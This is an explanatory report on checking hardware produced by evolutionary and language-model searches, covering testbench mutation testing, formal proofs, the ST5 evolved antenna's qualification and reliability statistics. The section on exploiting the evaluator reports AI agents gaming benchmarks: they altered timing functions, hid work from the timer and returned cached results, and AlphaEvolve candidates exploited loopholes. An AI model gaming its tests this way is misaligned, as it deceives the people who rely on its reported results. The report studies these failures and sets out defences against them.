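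Three testbenches detected none of their mutants. One was for an 8-bit adder, whose only mutant had an inverted sum, and another passed a square-wave generator with an inverted output. An optimiser using tests like these could remove or distort the logic the circuit exists to provide.

Bhadra's own suite shows how easily mutation testing can go wrong. At first, all 60 of its testbenches appeared to meet the 95% minimum. But the program had skipped 72 mutants that Bhadra believed no test could kill because they behaved exactly like the originals. When Bhadra ran them, the testbenches killed 36, so at least half of the exclusions were mistaken. The number of passing testbenches fell to 49, then to 46 when Bhadra stopped counting mutants that failed to compile and those that only a formal tool had caught.

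A separate, more serious bug made the program report a perfect kill rate when the file of hidden tests was missing, because every mutant failed for that reason alone. Bhadra fixed this by making the program stop unless the intact reference passes first. Any evaluator in an evolutionary search likewise needs to be checked against one design that must pass and several that must fail.

A high kill rate covers only the faults that the program can make. Bhadra's mutants each contain one small change, but an evolved circuit may differ from its ancestor in hundreds of places. Mutation testing also can't find a requirement missing from both the reference design and the tests. And engineers can overfit to the measurement. Bhadra had revised ten testbenches to reach 95%, and after the corrections only three did. Wrong candidates that a search has already produced might make more realistic mutants,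 because they contain the kind of fault that the testbench will have to detect.

### Generated tests and formal checks

Ping, Li and colleagues (2026) use tests where a proof would be possible. Their system, described in *POET*, starts from working RTL and evolves versions that use less power. A language model summarises the original design and suggests test inputs. A simulator then runs the original on those inputs and records its outputs, which the testbench uses as the correct answers. The search treats any candidate that passes as functionally equivalent to the original, although the tests cover only the inputs that the language model suggested.

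Ping and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of 40 circuits. All 40 final designs were correct, which they confirmed with equivalence checking as well as simulation. When they let the language model write the whole testbench, including the expected outputs that the method normally records from a working design, only 35 were correct.

This doesn't show that the tests would be reliable in a larger search. Most of the circuits were small, and each run had ten generations of ten new candidates, so there were few chances for the search to produce an incorrect design that passed the tests. The equivalence check at the end is also much better evidence that the 40 designs are correct than the testbenches used to select them.

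In *ARES*, Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2027) make formal verification part of the search. A language model edits the RTL one version at a time. Each version must give the same outputs as the original on 10,000 random inputs, and a commercial tool must then prove that the two match over sequences of inputs. Cuyckens and colleagues added the proof because random inputs can't exercise every part of a design. A version that omits a rarely used function therefore fails, even if it saves a lot of area.

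The proof applies to the RTL. Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and connections, which Cuyckens and colleagues check only with the 10,000 random inputs. Passing an equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist, which is common in industry, would extend the proof to the netlist.

One circuit, an arithmetic unit for low-precision numbers, had to pass an accuracy test instead of a proof. Its outputs had to stay within 0.1% of a high-precision calculation on 100,000 random blocks of data for each number format. The search cut the product of area, power and delay by an average of 72% on this circuit, compared with 18–34% on three circuits that had to pass the proof. The starting design was a language model's unoptimised draft with plenty of waste to remove, so the larger reduction isn't a sign of error, but it did come with the weakest check. By the $3/N$ rule, 100,000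 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000, assuming the search didn't use the same blocks to choose the design.

### Exploiting the evaluator: evidence from software

A candidate can also pass by interfering with the test, much as some evolved circuits scored well by picking up radio signals. The best figures come from searches for fast software, which similarly propose and score candidates in a loop.

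In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Their evaluator checked each kernel's outputs and measured its running time. Its safeguards, including a language model that read the code, rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| What the rejected software did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated with lower precision than the task required | 259 |
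| Altered the functions that measured time | 134 |
| Moved work to where the timer did not record it | 100 |
| Stored an earlier result and returned it during timing | 67 |
| Used other methods | 29 |

Whether lower precision counts as cheating depends on the specification. Lin and colleagues allow it in some problems if the outputs stay within a tight tolerance, much as engineers accept small errors in an approximate circuit. Altering the timer can't be justified this way. The 14.5% includes only what the safeguards detected, so it doesn't show how many faulty submissions got through.

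AlphaEvolve's users report similar trouble, again with software. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation program, but its candidates often scored well without solving the problem. One program returned a new type of list with "length" redefined. The mathematicians repeatedly had to stop a run, close a loophole and start again. The study is based largely on interviews and doesn't give a rate for these failures.

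Hardware languages offer fewer ways to interfere with a test than general programming languages do, but a simulated module can still print messages and read files, which a manufactured circuit can't do. The RTLLM testbenches in Bhadra's audit report success by printing a fixed line of text, so an evaluator that looks for this line must check that the candidate didn't print it. Synthesis discards print commands, so repeating the tests on the netlist is a useful safeguard.

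### Remedies and their limits

Keeping the evaluator out of the optimiser's reach prevents tampering, but engineers also have to test that the protection works. Part of Bhadra's suite has language-model agents improve existing circuits, and it disqualifies any agent that changes the tests or other protected files. The agents were also supposed to be able to read only the design files, but Bhadra later found that the program had not enforced this limit during the published runs. A protected evaluator can still measure the wrong thing, as AlphaEvolve's users found.

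Hidden tests stop an optimiser from fitting a design to the particular inputs it is given. They lose this advantage if the optimiser receives the results after every attempt, because it can then select designs that pass them, just as it does with visible tests. Hidden tests are therefore most useful at the end of the search, when their results no longer affect which candidates it produces.

Keeping reference solutions secret also makes the tests harder to audit. NVIDIA withholds the solutions to CVDP, its collection of hardware design problems, so that language models can't learn the answers. Bhadra looked at 302 of the problems and found no usable reference design, so mutation testing was impossible. An independent auditor with private access to the solutions could do that testing without publishing them.

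A final check has to be much stronger than it might seem. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 passing circuits were wrong and smaller than the rest. Suppose a final test suite detects 90% of wrong circuits. If it detects each one independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 survives is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The smallest survivor would then be wrong. Engineers who tested the circuits from smallest to largest and stopped at the first pass would choose the same circuit. The suite would have to detect more than 99.7% of wrong circuits to reduce the risk below 5%.

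The calculation changes if all 20 omit the same function, because one test of that function would reject all of them. This is a good reason to write final tests from the specification, requirement by requirement, instead of adding more random inputs. The tests should also come from different people and tools than the design. If one language model writes both, they may contain the same misinterpretation of a requirement, and the design will pass.

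Even without a golden reference, engineers can often test how outputs should relate to one another. For any multiplier, $a \times b$ must equal $a \times (b-1) + a$. The five-gate multiplier gives 6 for 3 × 2, so it should give 9 for 3 × 3, but it gives 7. Swapping the inputs would not reveal this fault, because the circuit always gives equal answers for $a \times b$ and $b \times a$. For an image filter, engineers could check that rotating the input by 90 degrees also rotates the output, although a filter that returned a blank image would pass.

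Results that look too good deserve inspection. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware could take for each task, and a kernel that beats this limit triggers a review. Circuit designers rarely have such a firm limit for area, but a sudden large saving is a good reason to look at what the search removed.

A second language model can catch familiar tricks with little effort. Bäuerle and colleagues used one to check for known loopholes before each experiment. It found many, but new ones still appeared during the search. Lin and colleagues use both a reviewing model and human reviewers to check any kernel before adopting it as a new baseline. Neither study measured how many faults its reviewing model missed, so there is little basis for treating a model's approval as evidence that a design is correct.

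### Whole processors

Language-model agents have begun to design complete processors, including cores for RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor must carry out. A whole processor is usually too large for a full equivalence proof, but engineers can use an instruction-set simulator, which calculates what every instruction should do, as a kind of golden reference. They can run the same program on the simulator and the new processor and compare the results after each step.

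How much passing a test suite shows depends on the programs in it. Processors work on several instructions at once, so an instruction that works alone may fail when it follows another. A processor with 40 instructions has about 100 million possible sequences of five, not counting the different numbers they could work on or the moments when an interrupt could arrive.

| Check | What a pass shows | What may remain unchecked |
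|---|---|---|
| Short test programs for each instruction | Each instruction works on the chosen values | Other values and interactions between instructions |
| Random programs, compared step by step with the simulator | Many combinations of instructions work | Events that the random programs rarely cause, such as badly timed interrupts |
| An operating system or benchmark running on an FPGA | The processor can run real software for billions of cycles | Unused instructions, errors that the software doesn't notice, and timing on the final chip |
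| A formal check over a limited number of cycles | No allowed program breaks the stated rules within that limit | Longer sequences and rules that nobody wrote |

Putting an FPGA in the search loop makes long tests practical. At 50 million cycles a second, it runs three billion cycles in a minute, far more than a detailed software simulation can. But engineers can see less of what happens inside an FPGA than inside a simulation, so they may have only the program's final output to judge by. The processor can make an error that doesn't change that output.

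The choice of benchmark matters even more when designs are scored by how fast they run it, because removing anything the benchmark doesn't use can then improve the score. For example, well-behaved programs run correctly without memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's data. A processor without it could pass a long series of such programs and be smaller. To detect the omission, the tests must include programs that attempt forbidden accesses and confirm that the processor blocks them.

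## How are antennas, analogue circuits and machines qualified when no proof is available?

A processor has an enormous but finite number of states, and exact rules govern how it moves from one to the next. But the lengths, voltages and temperatures in an antenna, an amplifier or a robot leg vary continuously, and engineers have only approximate equations for how these devices behave.

A proof can cover continuous quantities. The docking certificates that Jain and colleagues computed, for example, cover infinitely many positions and velocities. But a proof about equations applies to a real device only if the device follows those equations closely enough. Digital gates make this easier by pushing every signal back towards a clear 0 or 1, so a small physical error usually disappears at the next gate. In an analogue circuit, the error passes to the next stage and may grow.

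Real parts also differ from the ones in the model. A resistor sold as 1,000 ohms with a tolerance of 5% may have any value from 950 to 1,050 ohms. Performance depends on the surroundings too, such as the metal body that holds an antenna or the floor under a walking robot, and nobody can list every floor the robot might walk on.

Engineers qualify antennas, analogue circuits and machines by testing them when no proof is available. They build units by the same process as the product, expose them to the full range of operating conditions and usually a margin beyond it, and measure whether they still meet the specification. The best-documented evolved example is the antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) satellites.

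### The search for the ST5 antenna

Each ST5 satellite was about half a metre across, weighed about 25 kg and had one antenna on top and another underneath. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) sets out the requirements for these antennas. The main one was a gain of at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way round. In each of those directions, the antenna therefore had to send at least as much power as an ideal antenna spreading the same power evenly, for waves whose electric field rotates as they travel.

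The antenna also had to accept power from its cable without reflecting much of it. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR). If the ratio is $S$, the reflected share of the power is

$$\left(\frac{S-1}{S+1}\right)^2$$

The limit was 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz, which allows a reflection of 0.8%, and 1.5 at the receiving frequency of about 7,209 MHz, which allows 4%. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm tall and wide.

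Lohn and colleagues restricted the search to antennas with four identical wire arms, each turned 90° from the next. In one of their two encodings, a candidate was a short program for drawing a single arm. One command added wire of a given length and radius, and others turned the drawing direction about one of three axes. The computer ran the program and copied the finished arm three times. Programs could branch, which produced branched arms. The second encoding allowed no branches and listed the coordinates of the points along the arm, so an arm with four segments needed 12 numbers.

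For the branching antennas, the optimiser tried to minimise this score:

$$F = v_t'\,v_r' \times \Bigl(1 + 0.1\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\ 0.5 - g_{ij})\Bigr) \times (1 + 0.1\,n)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the simulated gain in one of many directions 5° apart, and $n$ is the number of those directions with gain below 0.01 dBic. $v_t'$ and $v_r'$ are the VSWRs at the transmitting and receiving frequencies, with an extra penalty above 1.15 and 1.25 respectively and no reward for going below 1.1. The best possible score is therefore 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. An antenna with perfect matching but a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions would score 1.21 × 2 × 2 = 4.84.

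This search allowed for differences between a simulated antenna and a real one in two ways. The specification required a gain of 0 dBic, but the score penalised anything below 0.5 dBic, which left a margin of about 12% in power for simulation errors. The evaluator simulated each candidate several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii to imitate manufacturing errors, and kept the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

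The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so modelling all of it for every candidate design would have been too slow. Lohn and colleagues replaced it with an infinite metal plane during the search, then simulated the resulting designs on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

Because the score traded one requirement against another, somebody still had to check the winner against each requirement separately.

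### A new orbit and a new antenna

The first evolved antenna was already in flight-qualification testing when NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the reference power, at all angles within 40° of the axis. Restricting the search to antennas with four identical arms had simplified it, but that symmetry produced a null, a direction with almost no signal, along the axis. No change to the shape of the arms could meet the new requirement while all four were identical.

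The team switched to a single arm and stopped allowing branches, since branching antennas had proved hard to build precisely. They also made the score depend on direction. For each direction, with target gain $T$, minimum $M$ and simulated gain $g$, the penalty before weighting was

$$p = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g \ge T\\ T-g & \text{if } M \le g < T\\ (T-M)+3(M-g) & \text{if } g < M\end{cases}$$

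From the axis out to 80°, the target gain was 2 dBic and the minimum was 0 dBic. A gain of 1 dBic had a penalty of 1, while a gain of −1 dBic had a penalty of 5. At the lower frequency, the team weighted shortfalls between 40° and 80° ten times as heavily as those closer to the axis. The score also penalised uneven gain around the axis, because the satellite would spin about 40 times a minute and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall.

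Changing the software and running the new search took less than a month. The resulting antenna, ST5-33-142-7, met the requirements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The old antenna's test results couldn't count towards qualifying the new one because the two had hardly any structure in common.

### What the team measured

The evidence for the antennas came from simulation, flight and measurements in Goddard's anechoic chamber. The chamber's walls absorb radio waves so that echoes don't distort the readings.

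| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the first antenna have enough gain? | Measured in the chamber |
| Did it reflect little enough power? | Measured slightly above the limits, then predicted to meet them with better matching |
| Would small errors in bending the wire matter? | Simulated with random changes to the shape |
| Would the satellite's body spoil the pattern? | Simulated with a plate like the satellite's top; the team also measured antennas on a mock-up of the satellite |
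| Did the redesigned antenna meet the new requirements? | Measured in the chamber |
| Would it survive launch and work in orbit? | Flight of three units |

Lohn and colleagues call the first antenna fully compliant, although its measured VSWR was slightly too high. They blame a mismatch in the test equipment. This is plausible, because a poor connection to the equipment also reflects power, but their claim that the antenna met the VSWR requirement therefore rested on a prediction. A second measurement with the connection corrected would have shown whether it did.

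The comparison with a conventional antenna is also less clear than it first appears. The mission's contractor designed an antenna from four wires wound in a helix. In a competition entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that their antenna met the requirements and the contractor's did not. But the mission managers had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain far from the axis, and the contractor designed for that and produced an antenna the managers found acceptable. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that both of the first evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's.

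Linden and colleagues report that efficiency on the mock-up was 38% with two helical antennas, 80% with one helical and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. They don't explain how they calculated efficiency, and they publish measured patterns for only the first two arrangements. The figures support using an evolved antenna but are hard to compare with those from other missions.

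Derek Linden helped to design the antennas and was chief scientist of the company that built the ST5 antenna. He told Microwave Journal that evolved antennas "have nearly always worked as predicted by simulation" when first built, but gave no count. Laboratory results for another of his team's designs, an evolved antenna element for a NASA communications satellite, agreed well with the simulation.

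Evolved transistor circuits have a worse record than evolved antennas, probably for a physical reason. A wire antenna has no amplifying parts, and its behaviour follows mainly from its shape and well-understood equations, so simulating it accurately doesn't depend on the design being conventional. Layzell warned that transistor models are less dependable outside the arrangements engineers normally use.

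### Shaking, heating and flight

Environmental tests check for failures such as cracking during launch, which would make an antenna useless even if its signal pattern were ideal. The 2003 and 2006 ST5 papers don't give the vibration levels or temperatures that the antennas were exposed to, but ESA's *GSTP X BAND ANTENNA*, a test document for another space antenna, shows a typical test sequence.

Engineers first inspect the antenna and measure its performance. They subject it to a shock and measure it again, then shake it at single frequencies and later with random vibration. Before and after each of these tests, they shake it gently through a range of frequencies to find where it resonates. If a resonance has moved, something may have cracked or come loose, even if the antenna looks intact. They then heat and cool the antenna in a vacuum for three cycles while measuring its VSWR. Finally,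 they repeat the full gain measurements.

Testing in a vacuum matters because no air carries heat away, so parts can reach temperatures they wouldn't reach in an ordinary oven. ECSS (2022), a European standard for space testing, distinguishes thermal vacuum tests from tests at room pressure.

These tests can be done without knowing how the optimiser found the shape, as long as the right properties are measured afterwards. A bent wire may keep its strength while the antenna's gain changes, and an evolved antenna looks bent even when its shape is correct, so a visual inspection wouldn't be enough.

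The three satellites, each with one evolved antenna, operated for about three months. Their success shows that the design could survive launch and support a mission, but it provides little evidence about rare manufacturing faults or wear over ten years.

### Corners and random variation

Before building many units of a design, engineers can simulate the likely variation in its parts. In corner analysis, they set each uncertain quantity to its lowest or highest expected value and simulate every combination, or corner. A chip with slow or fast transistors, low or high voltage and low or high temperature has 2³ = 8 corners, while ten such quantities would give 1,024.

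Corner analysis works well when performance steadily improves or worsens as each quantity changes, because the worst case is then at a corner. Evolved circuits may not behave this way. Suppose an evolved oscillator produces its output from the difference between two internal frequencies near 100 MHz, much as Thompson's simulated network did, and that difference drifts steadily from +25 kHz at 0 °C to −25 kHz at 70 °C. The output depends only on the size of the difference, so the oscillator would pass tests at both temperature corners, where it gives the correct 25 kHz, but would produce nothing at 35 °C.

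A sweep through the whole range would reveal the fault. Sweeping both upwards and downwards is worthwhile because some circuits with feedback stay in a faulty state after the cause has gone. Several of Bird and Layzell's oscillators did this when somebody unplugged a soldering iron.

Monte Carlo analysis uses random values instead of extremes. A program draws a value for every uncertain quantity from its expected distribution, simulates the resulting device and repeats this many times. If 990 of 1,000 simulated devices pass, the estimated share of good devices is 99%, with a standard error of

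$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{1000}} \approx 0.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

This error accounts only for random sampling. If the distributions are wrong or the model omits an effect, a million simulations will give a precise but wrong answer. The program also has to vary the right quantities together. All the transistors on one chip may be slightly fast, but neighbouring transistors also differ from each other, and an evolved circuit may depend on two of them being nearly identical.

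The random changes to the ST5 wires were a small Monte Carlo analysis inside the search. A few samples per candidate can easily miss a weakness. If 10% of the copies of a design would be faulty, five random samples have a 59% chance of including no faulty copy. The optimiser will favour designs whose faults were missed by chance, so the finished design needs to be tested on a new and much larger set of samples.

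### How many devices are enough?

Simulations of variation still rely on the model, so engineers also test a sample of real devices. The $3/N$ rule for random test inputs also applies to randomly chosen devices, but it is too rough for small samples. If $n$ devices all pass, the exact limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Devices tested without a failure | Failure rate below, at 95% confidence |
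|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of devices work, engineers need to test 59 devices with no failures. If they want to allow one failure, they have to decide this before the test and use 93 devices. By this standard, the three ST5 antennas would be very weak evidence, although nobody would judge a spacecraft antenna by its flight record alone.

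Testing one device many times can't replace testing many devices. Suppose 20% of the chips from a factory never work and the rest always do. An engineer who picks one chip and tests it 300 times has an 80% chance of seeing 300 passes. Those passes support a failure rate below 1%, but only for that chip in the conditions of the test. Testing ten chips 30 times each also gives 300 trials, but only a sample of ten for judging how chips differ.

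Repeated trials of a single device may not be independent. If a robot crosses the same floor 300 times in one afternoon, the battery and the dust are the same each time and the temperature barely changes. Similarly, 59 chips cut from one silicon wafer share most of that wafer's variations, so the sample should include several production batches.

The calculation also assumes that engineers test a single design chosen in advance. Testing many candidates makes a lucky pass more likely, as it does with a testbench. If 20 evolved finalists each work on exactly 95% of devices, they all narrowly miss the requirement of more than 95%, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes the 59-device test.

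Engineers can avoid this by using one set of devices to choose the finalist and a new set to qualify it. If they then change the design, even slightly, they need to restart the count unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

### Years of use in a few weeks

A sample of new devices doesn't show how they will behave after years of use. Accelerated ageing speeds up wear so that engineers can measure the effect sooner. For damage caused by a single chemical process, the usual formula is the Arrhenius equation, which gives the acceleration as

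$$A = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

The temperatures are in kelvins, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E_a$ is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the process. Suppose a chip normally runs at 55 °C and engineers age it at 125 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the process goes about 78 times faster, so 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of normal use. With 0.5 electronvolts, they represent only about two and a half years. Assuming the wrong mechanism can therefore make the predicted lifetime wrong by several years.

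Ageing is a particular difficulty for circuits that nobody understands. Engineers know from experience how transistors drift when used as switches, and a drift of a few percent rarely affects digital logic. But it might ruin a circuit that depends on a small difference between two components. Engineers therefore need to measure what the circuit does after ageing, not just check that its transistors still switch.

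Engineers also can't always monitor a circuit while it ages. The original tone discriminator began to make mistakes at 43 °C, so engineers ageing it at 125 °C would have to cool it before each measurement, because a failure at 125 °C would reveal nothing about how it had aged.

Machines need different tests, because hinges and gears wear with use. A joint that moves 100 times a day for five years makes about 182,500 movements, which a test rig could complete in just over two days at one per second. But rapid movement may heat the joint and soften its plastic, causing a failure that would not happen in normal use. Running several joints more slowly takes longer but matches real conditions better.

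A few faults are not caused by wear. A circuit with feedback can run normally for hours and then switch to another pattern, with no change in its parts or surroundings. Short evaluations during the search won't detect this, and heating the circuit may not make it happen sooner. The only direct test is to run several units at ordinary temperatures for a long time and record any brief errors.

### Evolving across the operating envelope

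Qualification can reject a fragile design, but it can't make the search produce a better one. To do that, the evaluator has to test candidates under the variation they will face in use. Thompson addressed this problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and he and Layzell returned to it in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

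The basic idea is to test every candidate on several chips, at several temperatures and supply voltages. If the score is the worst result instead of the average, good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure:

$$F(d) = \min_{c \in C} F(d,c)$$

where $C$ is the set of tested conditions. The drawback is that one noisy measurement can then ruin a good candidate's score.

Time is a more serious problem. The original tone-discriminator search needed about two weeks of measurements on one chip. Five chips, three temperatures and three voltages make 45 combinations. Testing each candidate design in all 45, one after another, would extend the same search to about 21 months, plus the time needed to heat and cool the chips.

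Engineers can save time by running several chips at once and keeping each in different conditions, such as one hot, one cold and one on a low supply voltage. But if one chip is always cold, a circuit may evolve that works on that chip only when it is cold. Swapping the conditions between chips every so often would prevent this, and so would a final test of every combination.

The score gives no reason to expect the design to work outside the tested range. A circuit evolved between 0 °C and 60 °C might fail at 65 °C. It could also fail between two tested temperatures, as the example of the two internal frequencies shows. The circuit may also have adapted to the chips used in the search, so the final sample of 59 devices from the earlier calculation can't include any of them.

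Evolution may make designs somewhat robust without extra testing. Layzell describes simulated searches in which the best design scored very highly but lost most of its score after any single mutation. The population usually moved to slightly lower-scoring designs that mutations harmed less. In hardware, a mutation to a connection can resemble a broken wire, so such designs may also tolerate some faults. This effect doesn't protect them from changes unlike mutations, such as cold weather.

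Another idea is to evolve the test conditions as well. One population contains designs, and the other contains faults or conditions that score well when they make the designs fail. This directs testing towards weak points without trying every condition. When Layzell wrote in 1998, this method had not yet succeeded in evolvable hardware, but engineers could use the same kind of search at the end of a project. They could keep the finished circuit fixed and use an optimiser to look for the combination of temperature, voltage and input that causes the largest error. Finding no failures would not prove that the circuit always works, but it would be stronger evidence than the same number of random tests if the optimiser could find faults planted on purpose.

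For robots, where physical tests are slow and can cause damage, Layzell points to Nick Jakobi's minimal simulations. These model only the few features of the robot and its surroundings that the desired behaviour needs. Everything else varies unpredictably between trials, so a controller that relies on it scores badly. Jakobi evolved controllers for walking on eight legs while avoiding obstacles, recognising shapes and tracking movement, and they coped well with very noisy conditions. Basic walking evolved within hours. The method relies on a person to decide which features matter. If walking depends on friction and the simulator models friction incorrectly, random variation elsewhere won't correct the mistake.

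### Wireless chips from Princeton

The same problems arise in a newer kind of search, in which a neural network replaces most of the simulation. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published one such method in December 2024. It designs the metal structures that guide, filter and radiate signals on wireless chips, along with the circuits connected to them. According to Wireless Design Online (2025), work that took weeks of skilled labour now takes hours.

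At millimetre wavelengths, the shape of a metal structure largely determines how it behaves. Even a grid of 16 × 16 squares, each either metal or empty, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible layouts, far too many to simulate. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict how a structure would reflect, transmit and radiate waves. An evolutionary algorithm then used these quick predictions to search for a structure with the desired properties.

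The designs look irregular, and Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* took its title from Sengupta's description of them. The group fabricated a handful of the designs and found that they worked. These tests are much better evidence than predictions alone, because they can reveal errors in both the neural network's predictions and the fabrication, but they don't show how often the method succeeds. Even if ten designs were chosen at random and all worked, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and researchers seldom choose at random which designs to build.

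Searching with a quick predictor also tends to overestimate the quality of the chosen design. Suppose 1,000 structures are equally good, and the predictor's error for each is random with a standard deviation of 0.5 decibels. The structure that looks best will, on average, appear about 1.6 decibels better than it is, because the optimiser has selected it largely for its error. Engineers can correct for this by running full electromagnetic simulations of the leading candidates to expose the predictor's errors, then building the best of them to find the simulator's errors.

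Human designers can judge a conventional filter partly by its shape, because they know which part sets which frequency. They can't do this with an irregular structure, so they are less likely to notice a gross error. Tests have to cover a much wider band than the intended frequency, because the structure may also pass or radiate signals at frequencies the score didn't include. They also have to cover several copies of the chip.

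Sengupta told SciTechDaily that the next step was to link several structures and eventually design whole wireless chips. In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project that he would lead, with government and industry taking part. Qualification will become harder as the designs grow, because neighbouring structures affect each other's fields. Two structures that pass when tested separately may fail when placed together, so engineers will have to measure the whole chip as well as its parts.

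## What risks remain when nobody can explain how a design works?

The question is whether people can explain how an evolved design's structure produces its behaviour. Most evolved hardware doesn't reason, although people sometimes speak of a design's "internal reasoning". An antenna, for example, is a bent wire, and a multiplier is a fixed arrangement of gates.

Engineers may be unable to explain a design because they do not know its rationale (why each part is there) or its mechanism (how the parts produce the result). They predict behaviour from the mechanism and can often do without the rationale. Engineers know the ST5 antenna's mechanism but not its rationale. Nobody can say what a particular bend in the wire is for, but the equations for wire antennas predict the signal pattern from the shape. For Thompson's tone discriminator, neither the rationale nor the mechanism was known.

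### The argument for requiring an explanation

Tests cover a finite number of conditions, and a product will encounter others in use. Engineers who know how a design works can calculate what it will do in untested conditions. Without that knowledge, engineers will find it harder to foresee failures, trace their causes and repair them.

Finite testing is less of a limitation for small digital circuits, because a program can try every pair of inputs to a design such as an 8-bit multiplier. But nobody can test even a design this simple at every combination of temperature, supply voltage and age.

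An explanation helps engineers predict how a design will behave only if it is correct and accounts for whatever will change. A neat but wrong explanation can be worse than none, because engineers who trust it may skip a test. They can check an explanation by using it to predict a result nobody has measured and then taking the measurement.

Failures are harder to foresee when nobody knows how a circuit works. For example, some evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron. Faults are also harder to diagnose, because an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate jobs. In conventional equipment, the power supply, the clock and each block of logic do have separate jobs, so engineers can trace a particular fault to a particular part.

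The claim about repair is the weakest. A technician can replace a faulty antenna without knowing how it works, and even an engineer who fully understands a finished chip can't rewire it. As Simon Moore, a computer engineer at Cambridge, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*, "you can't change the transistors". Understanding the design still helps engineers find a workaround in software or judge whether a replacement of the same design will fail in the same way.

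### How far Thompson and Layzell got

The tone discriminator is a good test of how much an explanation adds because Thompson and Layzell later tried to find out how it worked.

They drew the working cells as an ordinary logic diagram, although the circuit broke the rules that make such diagrams reliable. The diagram contained several feedback loops. Whenever the input was 1, it fixed the output of certain gates regardless of their other inputs, which broke the loops in most of the circuit. The parts without active loops settled within 20 nanoseconds and didn't change until the input returned to 0. The remaining loop, which supplied the output, was also still.

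The circuit's output depended on how long each pulse lasted, which was 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. The correct output appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The circuit was therefore timing each pulse, even though it seemed to be inactive while the pulse lasted.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They monitored the power consumption, which rises when transistors switch. It fell to its resting level during the pulse.
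- They connected internal signals to outside pins, one at a time. This sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. But they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and none was active during the pulse.
- They built a detector from two cells to catch pulses too short to see at the pins. It found none in the loops.
- They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never reproduced its success.
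- They rebuilt it from separate chips with similar relative delays. The copy didn't work either.

The search's history was more helpful. In it, the researchers found the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, this circuit oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length, while its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower one. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

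From this they worked out most of the final circuit. The length of the pulse sets the starting state of an oscillation in one part, and the other parts convert the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output. They could simulate this conversion and explain the effect of the cells with no connection to the output. Those cells lay on or beside the paths carrying these signals, and changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

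The researchers never found out what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, self-heating and metastability (a gate hovering between 0 and 1). They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

This partial explanation still helped answer whether the circuit might suddenly change its behaviour after running normally for hours. Thompson and Layzell found that every pulse forces the tone discriminator's logic back to the same fixed state, so they considered such a change highly unlikely. No test of reasonable length could have given them that assurance. But their argument covers only the logic, and the unidentified effect could still drift as the chip aged.

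Two later accounts overstate the limits that Thompson measured for the circuit. Sekanina, in *Evolvable Hardware*, writes that it worked only on its original chip. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited electromagnetic coupling, but Thompson and Layzell did not establish that such coupling played a part.

### Ordinary chips and proofs

For an ordinary chip, a synthesis tool can turn RTL into millions of gates, and no engineer could explain why each one is there. If customers accept those chips, they can't consistently reject an evolved circuit just because nobody can explain each of its gates.

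This reply works for evolved logic made of standard gates and controlled by a clock. AlphaEvolve's "counterintuitive" TPU circuit may well be an example. Engineers know how each gate behaves and what conditions it needs to behave that way, so they know the mechanism even if the arrangement is odd.

The comparison with synthesis fails for circuits like the tone discriminator, which used its cells in ways that the manufacturer's logic model doesn't describe. It is also weaker for logic evolved from random gates, which has no readable description unless somebody works one out afterwards. Synthesis starts from such a description, and engineers can return to it when something goes wrong.

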